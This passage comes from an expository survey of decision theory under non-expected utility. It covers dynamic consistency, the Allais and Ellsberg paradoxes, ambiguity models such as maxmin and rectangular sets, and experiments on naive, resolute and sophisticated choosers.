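Gustafsson considers such a preference irrational. The agent had reasons for adopting its plan, but they no longer apply after a low ticket, and merely having decided to do something isn't a further reason to do it.

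Perhaps the agent simply hates being money pumped. Before the professor pays his last $20 to get the full professorship back, he could reflect that he used to have it for free, and refuse in disgust. But by then he can't have it for free whatever he does. Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost: it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for nothing, but not for something one can no longer get for nothing. (The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that sunk costs never matter.)

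In the dean's other scheme, the payment comes before the professor has lost anything. Gustafsson answers that the professor can already predict that he won't keep the contract if he refuses to pay, so he should regard it as gone. This is hard to reconcile with Gustafsson's reply to those who excuse the $9,000 payment, where he insisted that only the agent's own preferences kept it from getting the free million. If that means the agent could have had the million, it seems odd to forbid the professor to mind losing his contract in the same way.

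### How much the agent has to remember

Machina's agent pays for its consistency with a long memory. Suppose that two people who square probabilities must each choose between A and B today. Years ago, one of them had a 75% chance of a million and the other an 80% chance, and both missed out. If r is the chance that each had of missing out, A is worth 1 by Machina's formula and B is worth

(1 − r/11)² + (10r/11)².

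B is better when r is above about 0.218, so the first person (r = 0.25) takes B and the second (r = 0.20) takes A, although they have the same money, the same options and the same attitude to risk. Neither can decide without knowing the odds of something that could have happened long ago but didn't. If that would have led to further choices, they also have to remember what they would have chosen.

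Hammond's question of how far back to look is therefore a serious problem for Machina. A defender can reply that the tree begins when the agent first considers the decision, but then the agent's choice depends on when it happened to start thinking, a weakness that resolute choice shares.

The proposal also conflicts with backward induction, because the agent can't settle a later choice without knowing what else might have happened. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which two players move one after the other, and the second sees the first's move. Backward induction would normally give this game a single solution, apart from ties, but the game has three equilibria if the second player has preferences of Machina's kind. The second player's preferred move depends on how likely the first player was to make each move, and the first player's best move depends on what the second will do.

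### Preferences that need less memory

Gul and Lantto's weaker consistency condition, which amounts to betweenness, limits how past risks can affect an agent's choices. They read Machina as saying that a missed branch can affect an agent by leaving it disappointed or elated. If the agent can still have one of its best original options and has gained no new ones, it has no reason to feel either, so they require it to still find that option acceptable. The mother violates this condition because the toss was her best option and she refuses to repeat it when she could. The agent that squares probabilities also violates it, but some agents with Allais preferences satisfy it.

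One example is an agent that gives "nothing" eleven times the weight of any other prize. If p₀, p₁ and p₅ are the probabilities of $0, $1M and $5M, it values a lottery at

(1·p₁ + 2·p₅) / (11·p₀ + p₁ + p₅).

Rules of this form belong to a family called *weighted utility*. The agent values L1 at 1, L2 at about 0.991, L3 at about 0.011 and L4 at 0.02, so it has the Allais preferences. It also satisfies betweenness. For instance, it is indifferent between a sure $1M and an 11-in-12 chance of $5M, and it values any mixture of the two at exactly 1 as well.

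Lotteries can be plotted on a diagram with the probability of the worst prize on one axis and that of the best prize on the other. Expected utility theory requires the lines joining equally good lotteries to be straight and parallel, while betweenness requires only that they be straight. Gul and Lantto prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy betweenness behaves in each decision tree like an expected utility maximiser, but its utility function may differ between trees.

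To find the function for a given tree, we subtract the value of the best available plan from each prize's utility and multiply the result by the prize's weight. If tickets 12–100 pay a million, the best plan is worth 1, and the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M become −11, 0 and 1. If those tickets pay nothing, the best plan is worth 0.02, and the utilities become −0.22, 0.98 and 1.98. So in the first tree, where the agent can be sure of a million, it is far more afraid of ending up with nothing than in the second.

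This way, the agent has to remember only one number, the value of the best plan at the start of the tree. With its utilities for the tree fixed, it can work backwards from the last choice and ignore the branches it missed. After a low ticket in the first tree, it values A at 0 and B at about −0.09, so it takes A. In the second tree, it values A at 0.98 and B at 1.78, so it takes B. Both choices match its original plan. The agent still needs to know where the tree began, though, because the number depends on the starting point.

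### Valuing the last stage first

We can instead adjust the earlier preferences to match the later ones by giving up reduction. A passage that Dekel and colleagues quote shows that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern already suspected this was the assumption to change if a theory was to allow for a taste for gambling. The economist Uzi Segal worked out such a theory in 1990.

On Segal's approach, the agent starts with the last stage. It replaces each later lottery by its *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum it finds exactly as good, and then values the first stage as a lottery over these sums. If p₁, p₂, … are the chances of going on to the lotteries X₁, X₂, …, the whole is worth

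V(CE(X₁) with probability p₁, CE(X₂) with probability p₂, …).

Economists speak of *recursive utility* when the agent uses the same rule V at every stage.

Suppose the agent squares probabilities at both stages and tickets 12–100 pay a million. At the last stage, A has a value of 1 and B has a value of about 1.653. At the first stage, the plan to take B therefore gives an 11% chance of a sum with a utility of 1.653 and otherwise a million. It is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008. The plan to take A is worth 1, so the agent plans to take B and does so. The table compares the three ways of valuing the options in this tree:

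| | A before the draw | B before the draw | A after a low ticket | B after a low ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing plans and valuing options afresh | 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 1.653 |
| Counting past risks | 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Valuing the last stage first | 1 | 1.008 | 1 | 1.653 |

The agent in the bottom row refuses the trader's first offer. It owns L2 as a two-stage draw worth 1.008, so it won't give up the draw for $995,000, and nobody can sell B back to it.

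The agent's preferences satisfy a version of independence that applies between stages, which Segal called *compound independence*. If two lotteries differ only in what one branch leads to, the agent prefers the lottery where that branch leads to the option it likes better. So improving a later option never makes an earlier plan worse, whatever the other branches pay. The agent still violates independence within a single stage. If someone draws one ticket and announces its number straight away, the agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as before.

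### Caring when the uncertainty ends

L2 is now worth 0.990 if the agent hears the ticket's number at once, and 1.008 if it first hears whether the number is low. The prizes and their probabilities are the same in both cases. An agent that owns L2 would pay about $18,000 for the extra announcement, even though it can't use the information. If it pays $17,000, it ends up with $17,000 less on every ticket than if it hadn't bought the announcement.

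The agent sometimes prefers to learn a result all at once rather than in stages. A half chance of a million is worth 0.25 to it if it learns the result at once. Suppose instead that it first hears that its chance has risen to three quarters or fallen to one quarter, each equally likely. Those chances are worth 0.5625 and 0.0625, and a coin toss between them is worth only 0.1875, so the agent would pay not to hear the interim news.

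This is a sure loss in dollars. But someone waiting for the results of a medical test may care a great deal whether she gets partial news on Monday or everything on Friday, and if she pays for peace of mind, she gets something for her money. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, agree with the economist David Kreps that the timing of news can matter to people psychologically even if they can't use the news. This defence is plausible when the stages are days or months apart. It doesn't help an agent that pays $17,000 for an announcement one second before the next, and the formula doesn't take the length of a stage into account.

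Sometimes there is no fact about which stage comes first, as in the many games where two players choose at the same time and may each randomise. A player can think of her own random choice as happening before or after her opponent's. The order makes no difference under reduction, but Dekel and colleagues find that without reduction, a player who follows Segal's approach faces a different lottery depending on which order she imagines. If both players imagine themselves moving first, every finite two-player game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each best against the other, but some games have none if both imagine themselves moving second. The equilibria are guaranteed to be the same on either view only if both players maximise expected utility. So an agent that gives up reduction may have to base its choice on a purely imagined order of events.

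### Departing from expected utility more than once

Sarin and Wakker ask how far an agent can use an alternative to expected utility at several stages. Their test, *sequential consistency*, requires that if the agent values every stage by a rule from some family, such as the rank-dependent rules, its resulting values for whole plans also fit a rule from that family. Otherwise, someone who finds the axioms of rank-dependent utility convincing would violate them when comparing plans.

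The agent that squares probabilities at both stages fails this test. Suppose it plans to take B, and the prize on ticket 1 improves slightly. In valuing the plan, the agent gives this improvement a weight of 0.0021 if tickets 12–100 pay a million, but about 0.036 if they pay a sum with a utility of 1.8. Under a rank-dependent rule, the weight can depend only on the order of the prizes, which is the same in both cases, with nothing at the bottom and $5M at the top. The agent's weight changes because the utility of B's certainty equivalent lies between 1, the utility of a million, and 1.8.

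Sarin and Wakker prove that an agent with a rank-dependent rule can pass only by maximising expected utility at every stage except the last. An agent with a betweenness rule may depart from expected utility only at the first stage. Weighted utility passes only if it reduces to expected utility. The *multiple priors* rule for unknown probabilities faces no such restriction. Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak obtained a very similar result for rank-dependent and betweenness rules from different assumptions, which concern the value people place on information for its own sake.

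The agent in the running example may therefore keep squaring probabilities once it knows that the ticket is low, but it has to treat the first announcement as an expected utility maximiser would. It then values the plan to take B at 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.653, or about 1.072. This works only if the agent knows which stage is last. If it learns that the $5M prize will itself be a lottery, the draw for that prize is no longer the last stage, and the agent has to stop squaring the probabilities in that draw.

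An agent can reasonably reject sequential consistency, since it need not value whole plans by the same kind of rule as single stages. Sarin and Wakker suggest that anyone who dislikes these restrictions could treat them as an argument for expected utility, but they prefer flexibility. They imagine a firm that decides on production, learns its unit costs, and then chooses its marketing before it knows the size of the market. They argue that the firm can work backwards through this decision tree without committing to do the same in a tree where it would learn about the market first.

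Recursive preferences can also depend on the past. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) studies agents that value later stages first but whose patience and attitude to risk vary with their history, for example with what they are used to consuming. Since a full history grows with every period, Haskell looks for the least such an agent needs to remember. The agent can treat two histories as the same if they leave it in the same physical situation, each possible continuation is equally good after either, and they stay equivalent after any further step they share. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that remembered any less could not work backwards through its decisions.

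That answers part of the objection about long memories, but not for Machina's agent. Haskell assumes that if one continuation is at least as good as another in every state, the agent also finds it at least as good beforehand. The agent's later preferences can then depend on what it has experienced, but not on what its plan would have paid in states that didn't occur. After a low ticket, it must rank A and B the same way whether the other tickets would have paid a million or nothing.

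## Unknown probabilities and the arrival of information

So far the agent has known the odds of every ticket. When it doesn't, Savage's sure-thing principle replaces the independence axiom. Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the standard example of a violation of this principle, and a single announcement about the drawn ball is enough to reverse the agent's plan.

### The Ellsberg urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on its colour:

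| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. They know that 30 balls win for red and 60 for black-or-yellow, whereas the number could be anything from 0 to 60 for black and from 30 to 90 for red-or-yellow. P2 rules out this pattern because the two bets in each pair pay the same on a yellow ball. No single set of probabilities explains it either, since the first preference requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

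Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a widely used model of it, the *maxmin* rule, in 1989. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility under each probability distribution in a set and values the bet at the lowest result. For the urn, every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If utility equals dollars, red is worth 1/3 of the prize, and black is worth nothing because there may be no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls, and black-or-yellow is worth 2/3.

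### A reversal after one announcement

Suppose a helper looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100; otherwise, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, and planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow. The agent prefers the first of these bets, and so plans to bet on black.

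The helper announces that the ball is not yellow. The agent conditionalises every distribution in its set, so the probability of red becomes

(1/3) / (1/3 + b),

which ranges from 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, to 1, if none are. Red is now worth 1/3 and black is worth nothing, so the agent bets on red. Siniscalchi works through the same reversal with amber, blue and green balls. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and does so.

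Before the announcement, black and yellow hedge each other because they always total 60 balls, so fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, the agent is left with a bet on black alone, and the number of black balls is unknown.

A trader can use this much as he used the Allais preferences. The agent owns red-or-yellow and pays $5 to exchange it for black-or-yellow. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it pays another $5 to bet on red instead of black. It ends up with the payoff of its original bet, minus $5 if the ball is yellow and $10 if it isn't. An agent with foresight avoids these two trades but is exposed to a larger loss. If it owns black-or-yellow and knows that someone will offer it a free swap from black to red, it will pay up to $33.33 to cancel the offer. That is half the bet's value to it, whereas the agent that squares probabilities would pay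 less than 1% of its million.

### Dilation

The announcement made the agent's opinion about red vaguer. In the urn example, only one of the two possible announcements has this effect, but in other cases every possible announcement can have it. Statisticians call the latter *dilation*.

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with 200 numbered cards. Among the odd cards, 33 are red, M are blue and 67 − M are yellow, and the even cards have the same composition. All the players know about M is that it lies between 1 and 67. Consider a bet that wins on a blue card if the number is odd and on a yellow card if it is even. It wins with M + (67 − M) = 67 of the 200 cards, so its chance is 33.5% whatever M is. Once the player learns that the card is odd, the chance is between 1% and 67%, and if she learns that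 it is even, the chance is between 0% and 66%.

A bet on red has a 33% chance of winning both before and after the player hears the parity. Under the maxmin rule, she therefore prefers the mixed bet beforehand and red afterwards, whichever parity she hears, and she can predict this change. She still knows everything she knew about the cards, but she has also learned which of two unknown numbers her bet depends on, and the two no longer offset each other.

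Dilation also means that the worst cases after each possible piece of news need not average to the worst case before it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) gives the example of a policy that is equally likely to do harm or good. Its effect lies between −3 and −1 if it is harmful and between 1 and 3 if it is beneficial, and the decision maker is sure that the average effect is zero. She will see a study that correctly identifies the kind of policy 90% of the time. After a bad result, the average effect lies between −2.4 and −0.8, and after a good one, between 0.8 and 2.4. The average of the two worst cases, −2.4 and 0.8, is −0.8. Approving the policy whatever the study finds is therefore worth 0 if she evaluates the plan as a whole, but −0.8 if she takes the worst case separately for each result.

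The lower figure combines two worst cases that no distribution in her original set allows together. The worst case after a bad result is that the policy has large effects, and the worst case after a good result is that it has small ones.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, restore consistency by including such combinations from the start. They call a set of distributions *rectangular* if combining one member's probabilities for the announcements with other members' probabilities after each announcement always gives a distribution in the set.

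To apply this to the urn, let y be the probability of yellow and r the probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow. The original set allows any y from 0 to 2/3 and any r from 1/3 to 1, but only in pairs where (1 − y)·r = 1/3. The rectangular enlargement allows every pair of values in these ranges. In the enlarged set, the probability of red-or-yellow, y + (1 − y)·r, is lowest when y = 0 and r = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. The probability of black-or-yellow, y + (1 − y)·(1 − r), falls to 0 when y = 0 and r = 1.

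| | Original set, before the announcement | Enlarged set, before the announcement | Either set, after "not yellow" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, with yellow also paying | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, with yellow also paying | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now plans to bet on red and does so, but it no longer prefers black-or-yellow. The same can happen when the uncertainty is less extreme. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, consider an urn with between 15 and 45 black balls. With the original set, the value of red-or-yellow is 1/2 and the value of black-or-yellow is 2/3. Enlarging the set leaves the value of red-or-yellow unchanged and lowers that of black-or-yellow to 4/9.

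The distribution with y = 0 and r = 1 describes an urn with 90 red balls, although the agent knows that there are 30. Any rectangular set with more than one distribution has this kind of conflict, because changing y or r alone moves the probability of red away from 1/3. Under the maxmin rule, an agent that expects this announcement and insists on full consistency must therefore either disregard the number of red balls or assign black an exact probability.

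Epstein and Schneider admit that consistency is problematic in the urn example. They also distinguish the distributions an agent thinks possible from the set that describes its choices, which includes the effects of reasoning backwards. So the agent can choose as if there might be 90 red balls without believing that there might be. Bastianello and colleagues describe the set as a panel of experts who can each veto the ranking of two policies. Enlarging the set adds experts who combine one member's forecast of the announcement with other members' forecasts of what would follow. This keeps the panel from reversing its advice, but the advice may then depend on an opinion none of the original experts holds.

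The case for rectangular sets is stronger where the uncertainty itself comes in steps. Suppose a price moves up or down by one unit each day, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise is between 40% and 60% and may differ from day to day. The agent's set is then rectangular without any enlargement. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that uses the maxmin rule at every point, and gives every possible event a positive probability, is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditionalises each member. There is a similar result about computation in *Markov decision processes*, which are models in which a decision maker's actions affect the chances of moving from one situation to another. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), when those chances are uncertain, the rectangular sets are the ones that permit a step-by-step solution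 whatever the rewards, the starting point and the discount factor.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the series of announcements. If the helper were going to announce whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the agent could keep its preference for black-or-yellow. So the agent's preference between two bets can depend on which fact about the ball it will hear first, even if it must bet before hearing anything.

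### Updating that depends on the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep the original set of priors and change how the agent updates it. In the simplest version of their proposal, the agent conditionalises only the priors under which its plan is still its best remaining option.

If a yellow ball pays $100, the agent plans to bet on black. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it keeps only the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. The probability of black then lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The agent values each bet at its lowest probability of winning, which is 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so it bets on black as planned. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red. It therefore keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black, and bets on red.

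In these two trees, the agent could also keep to its plans by always giving red and black equal probabilities after "not yellow". Hanany and Klibanoff show that this can become impossible if the agent may also choose a hedge, which pays $60 if the ball is red or black and the same as the other options if it is yellow. The hedge doesn't change the agent's favourite plan in either tree. But to prefer a bet on black to a certain $60 after "not yellow", the agent must think black has a probability of at least 0.6, and in the other tree it must think the same of red. No single updated set of probabilities can satisfy both requirements.

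Hanany and Klibanoff place their approach in the tradition of McClennen and Machina, since what the agent planned affects what it does later. Here the plan does so by changing the agent's beliefs, which is harder to accept. Two people can watch the same draw and hear the same announcement, then disagree about whether red or black is more likely, only because a yellow ball would have paid one of them and not the other. Hanany and Klibanoff note that one can see this kind of consistency as rationalisation, since the agent adopts beliefs that support its earlier choice. But unlike the enlarged set, these updated beliefs never contradict the known number of red balls.

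Their proposal also protects only the chosen plan, and only against options that were available. They prove that no rule for replacing one set of distributions with another can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available plans. Nor can such a rule always preserve the agent's preference for the chosen plan over unavailable ones, or always keep a strict preference for that plan strict.

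### Which announcements the agent expected

Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, denies that Ellsberg preferences conflict with dynamic consistency. The argument about the urn assumes that the agent planned only for hearing "yellow" or "not yellow". But the agent may also have thought it might hear nothing. Its initial choice of black is then a plan for two situations, hearing "not yellow" and hearing nothing, and it may prefer red in the first and black in the second. Whichever colour it favours at the start agrees with one of these later preferences, so a preference for red after "not yellow" doesn't by itself make the agent inconsistent.

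Hill illustrates this with an investor who may hear partial news about a drug trial. He gives her beliefs, including a two-thirds chance of hearing nothing, that produce the Ellsberg preferences and satisfy both separability and his version of dynamic consistency. He also proves that if she is certain to hear exactly one of the two announcements, consistency requires a rectangular set, which rules out the Ellsberg preferences. He concludes that a consistent person with these preferences must have a different decision tree in mind, and that an analyst who finds that her set is not rectangular should check the model.

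This is good advice for analysts, who often draw the tree without asking the decision maker. It is less helpful when a person knows exactly what she will hear. An experimenter can explain the procedure and test whether people have understood it. If someone passes the test and still prefers black-or-yellow, she is inconsistent by Hill's definition. Hill accepts that the usual objection would apply to a person who had the Ellsberg preferences and envisaged exactly that tree, but he points out that critics have to show that both conditions hold.

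Hill uses the same idea to answer the charge that ambiguity-averse people refuse free information. A sophisticated agent that has chosen black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow will refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow before it bets, because it knows that it would switch to red. Hill objects that this calculation uses the same beliefs whether the agent accepts or refuses the information. Accepting changes what the agent expects to hear, which may change a consistent agent's present beliefs about the ball. He compares this to insuring a house. If insured owners take less care, the buyer should assign a higher probability to damage if she insures than if she doesn't.

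Hill proves that, once we allow for this, the value of the information is non-negative for every set of options if and only if each distribution the agent would hold after accepting is one it would also hold after declining. The condition always holds if the agent expected the information anyway. In another of Hill's examples, the investor expects to learn whether the drug performs at the regular level, and someone offers to tell her whether it performs badly. She accepts if she would learn this in addition to the news she expects, but she may refuse if she would learn it instead, because accepting would then mean giving up that news.

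The urn fits this account less well. After accepting the information, a consistent agent needs a rectangular set of distributions. Hill's condition requires that set to lie within the original one, where red always has a probability of 1/3, so it can contain only one distribution. The agent would then have to settle on exact odds for black just because it had accepted the information. If it doesn't, it will refuse the information for some sets of options. Hill takes refusal as a sign that the agent expects to lose other information, but this is hard to believe of an agent that otherwise expected none.

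### The dispute over what the reversals show

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think problems of this kind count against the whole approach. They argue that if we accept the Ellsberg choices as rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. They also complain that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with the ordinary concept and lack a useful account of updating.

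Each complaint applies to at least one of the agents above. The agent that updates to suit its plan takes account of a prize it can no longer win when choosing its bet. The sophisticated agent pays to avoid hearing about the ball. An expected utility maximiser can revise its probabilities by conditionalisation, but an agent with a set of distributions must also decide which ones to keep.

In his reply, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) argues that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. With the urn, as in the Allais case, the agent gives up information to gain commitment.

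Al-Najjar and Weinstein can answer that an expected utility maximiser never faces this trade-off. But it avoids the trade-off by giving black a single exact probability, such as 1/3, and betting as if it knew the composition of the urn. Someone who thinks the evidence does not support such precision may reasonably put up with the occasional refusal. The reversals therefore show that ambiguity aversion has a drawback, and whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on how arbitrary one finds the exact probability.

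### Statistical rules chosen in advance

Statisticians face a similar conflict when they choose a procedure before seeing the data. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) examine rules for choosing between two treatments. One popular criterion, *minimax regret*, selects the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A rule's regret is how much worse it does on average than someone who knew the true success rates.

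If a coin toss assigns each person to a treatment, the resulting rule scores each treatment as the size of its group times the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half, and picks the treatment with the higher score. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 people recover on the first treatment and 99 of 100 on the second. The scores are 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the rule picks the treatment with a 55% success rate over the one with 99%.

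Few doctors would carry out that plan. Lim and Park prove that a doctor whose beliefs justified it would be certain that the success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The example, from the economist Jörg Stoye, is extreme because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 people and found that the rule fairly often rejects a treatment that an ordinary significance test would favour, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

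In Lim and Park's alternative, the statistician first decides how she would evaluate her options after each possible set of data, for instance by the worst case within a confidence region. She then averages these values, weighting each by how likely she thinks the data are. This makes her a sophisticated planner in Strotz's sense, and she never wants to depart from her rule. She needs beliefs about what the data will look like, but not about every quantity behind them. Lim and Park mention a development economist who knows roughly what studies of cash transfers tend to find but couldn't give probabilities for everything that might explain the findings.

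Ellsberg's urn doesn't meet even this requirement, because the agent has no single probability for hearing "yellow". The method does apply to the numbered cards, because odd and even are equally likely. It values the mixed bet at 0.5%, the average of 1% and 0%, although everyone knows that the bet wins 33.5% of the time. In a paper on partial identification, Lim warns against this and recommends taking the worst case after the data only if doing so adds no new beliefs about the unknown quantity to the original set. In the policy example, the decision maker meets this condition if she knows nothing about the size of the effect within each range, but not if she is also sure that the average effect is zero.

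## What people do in sequential choice experiments

Someone who violates independence must also violate separability, dynamic consistency or reduction when choosing in sequence. Economists have run experiments to find out which of these conditions people violate, and whether they choose naively, resolutely or with foresight.

### The common-ratio effect in steps

Most of the experiments start from the *common-ratio effect*, a relative of the Allais preferences. Many people prefer £30 for sure to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair of options divides both chances in the first by four, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs.

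In a decision tree, the effect makes people reverse a plan when the missed branch pays nothing. Someone with a 25% chance of reaching the choice plans to gamble on the £50, but takes the £30 once they reach it. The agent that squares probabilities never reverses its plan in this case, because it did so only when the other tickets paid a million.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, broke the change from large chances to small ones into steps. Different groups of participants faced different versions of the problem for real money. With the prizes above, the first version would be a plain choice between £30 and the 80% chance of £50, and four changes lead from it to the version with small chances:

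| Change | Principle that says it should not matter |
| --- | --- |
| The participant chooses only after surviving a 75% risk of getting nothing | Separability |
| The participant must make a binding choice before that risk instead of after it | Timing independence |
| The binding choice appears as a choice between two complete two-stage lotteries | Frame independence |
| Each two-stage lottery appears as a single lottery with the same overall chances | Reduction |

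If people choose differently in the first and last versions, at least one of the four principles must have failed. Cubitt and colleagues found that timing independence failed. People who had to commit to a choice before the risk was resolved chose differently from people who chose after it had turned out in their favour.

Timing independence is dynamic consistency tested by comparing one group's binding plans with another group's later choices. The two groups chose differently, so the participants can't all have been resolute, because resolute people would choose the same way in both cases. The test doesn't distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones, because both take the same option when there is only one choice to make. It also can't show which individuals would have changed their minds, because it compares groups.

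Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, gave the same people several versions of a choice problem. They found that how often people violated dynamic consistency and reduction depended a good deal on the size of the probabilities, so a rate measured with one set of probabilities may not hold for another.

### Whether a survived risk matters

Separability had held up better than other principles in the 1998 experiment and in later ones, which is surprising if people take past risks into account, as Machina suggested. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer therefore tested separability on its own in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (2010). They offered 377 people at the University of Nottingham one choice each, for real money, between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14.

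One group of 48 people chose straight away whether to take the gamble. The other 329 first faced a 75% risk of earning nothing from the task. Some picked one square on a screen where six of the eight squares lost, and others picked six squares in turn where only one of the eight lost. The 96 who survived then made their choice. Of those who chose straight away, 56% took the gamble, compared with 48% of those who had survived a single pick and 52% of those who had survived six. These differences could easily be due to chance.

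Afterwards, participants answered hypothetical questions that tested for the common-ratio effect. About 53% preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and 88% did when both chances were small. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* explains that random mistakes can produce some of this effect, because options with small chances differ little in expected utility and people who choose with random error are then more likely to pick the worse one. But such mistakes push a group towards an even split, and this group moved away from one.

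Most participants, then, seem to have had preferences that violate independence. If the survivors had taken into account the risk they had already faced, or had kept to the plan that looked best at the start, we would expect about 88% of them to gamble, but only half did. A modest effect of past risk could go undetected in groups of about fifty, but an effect this large would be unlikely to.

Two effects may have cancelled out, since a person who has just been lucky may not want to take another risk. The participants' explanations don't support this, because only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

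The result is stronger evidence against Machina's description of people than against McClennen's. Participants had nothing to decide until they had survived, so many of them may never have made a plan to keep.

### Sorting people into types

To separate naive people from sophisticated ones, an experimenter needs a tree with an earlier choice, and preferably some evidence of what people expect to do later. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, point out that people have no incentive to report a plan honestly unless it binds them, and that a binding plan changes the task. So they recorded how much people would pay to play each tree, as well as the choices people made in it.

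In one of their trees, the participant first chooses whether to stop or go on. Stopping gives a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1. Going on gives a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise nothing. Take someone who shows the common-ratio effect and whose favourite plan is to go on and gamble:

- If she is naive, she goes on but then takes the £30. She ends up with £1 less than stopping would have given her, whichever way the first draw turns out.
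- If she is resolute, she goes on and gambles.
- If she is sophisticated, she stops.

Her bid for the tree also helps show whether she is sophisticated. A naive or resolute person bids what her favourite plan is worth to her, while a sophisticated person bids less because she doesn't expect to carry it out.

Fifty students at the University of York, in groups of five, made choices in twelve decision trees and bid on each one. For one tree drawn at random, the highest bidder in each group paid the second-highest bid out of a £20 fee and received whatever the tree had paid her. Hey and Lotito then fitted a rank-dependent rule with random errors to each student's 24 answers three times, treating the student as naive, resolute or sophisticated, and chose the type that fitted best. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Of the 28 who clearly departed from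 expected utility, 15 were classified as naive, 12 as resolute and 1 as sophisticated.

Some of these labels have little evidence behind them. For one student whom Hey and Lotito counted as naive, the three types fit almost equally well, with probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The best-fitting rule for this student raises each probability to a fixed power, as the agent that squares probabilities does. Someone who follows such a rule never wants to change plans in these trees, so all three types would act alike apart from their errors.

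*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) reports a later experiment in which participants divided money, which gives more information than choosing between two options. Each participant divided €40 between Left and Right. A random draw picked one side, and the participant divided the money on that side between Left and Right again. A second draw determined which part she could keep. Participants knew the probabilities, which varied over 27 problems, and were paid for one of the problems.

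Suppose that Left has a 60% chance in the first draw, and in the second draw an 80% chance after Left or a 60% chance after Right. For a moderately cautious person who gives small chances too much weight, the four types would divide the money as follows, to the nearest euro:

| Type | Amount on Left in the first round | Amount on Left in the second round, if Left was drawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | €20 | €14 |
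| Naive | €29 | €20 |
| Resolute | €29 | €23 |
| Sophisticated | €25 | €17 |

The naive person and the resolute person start the same way, but the naive person reconsiders after the first draw and spreads her money more evenly.

The resolute type best fitted 39 of the 71 participants in Rome, the sophisticated type 16, the naive 9 and the myopic 7. For 36 participants, one type fitted significantly better than all the others, and of these 61% were resolute and 17% sophisticated. The share of naive participants was one half in York but about one eighth in Rome, which suggests that it depends heavily on the task.

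### Why the experiments disagree

The resolute majority in Rome is hard to reconcile with the survivors in Nottingham, who chose as if they had no plan to follow. Practice may explain the difference. People in Nottingham made only one choice, while participants in Rome met the same two-stage structure 27 times and had to wait 45 seconds before confirming each first decision. Students in York had fifteen minutes for each set of four trees and could play them for practice as often as they liked. Hey and Lotito, who had not expected so many students to be resolute, suspect that this time led them to work out a strategy and stick to it.

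The experiments also differ in how they pay participants. If a random draw decides which of many problems is paid, the whole session becomes one large decision tree. A participant's answers then reveal her preferences about each problem only if she treats it separately from the others. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer avoided assuming this by paying for a single choice per person, because the assumption is close to the principle they wanted to test. It is also awkward for a study that finds a resolute majority, since resolute people violate separability. Most participants probably did take the problems one at a time, but an experiment that pays by random draw can't confirm it.

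It also weakens the incentives. Students in York had little reason to think hard about a sequence of small lotteries, because a decision affected a student's earnings only if its tree was drawn and she was the highest bidder in her group, which happened one time in sixty on average.

### Experiments with unknown probabilities

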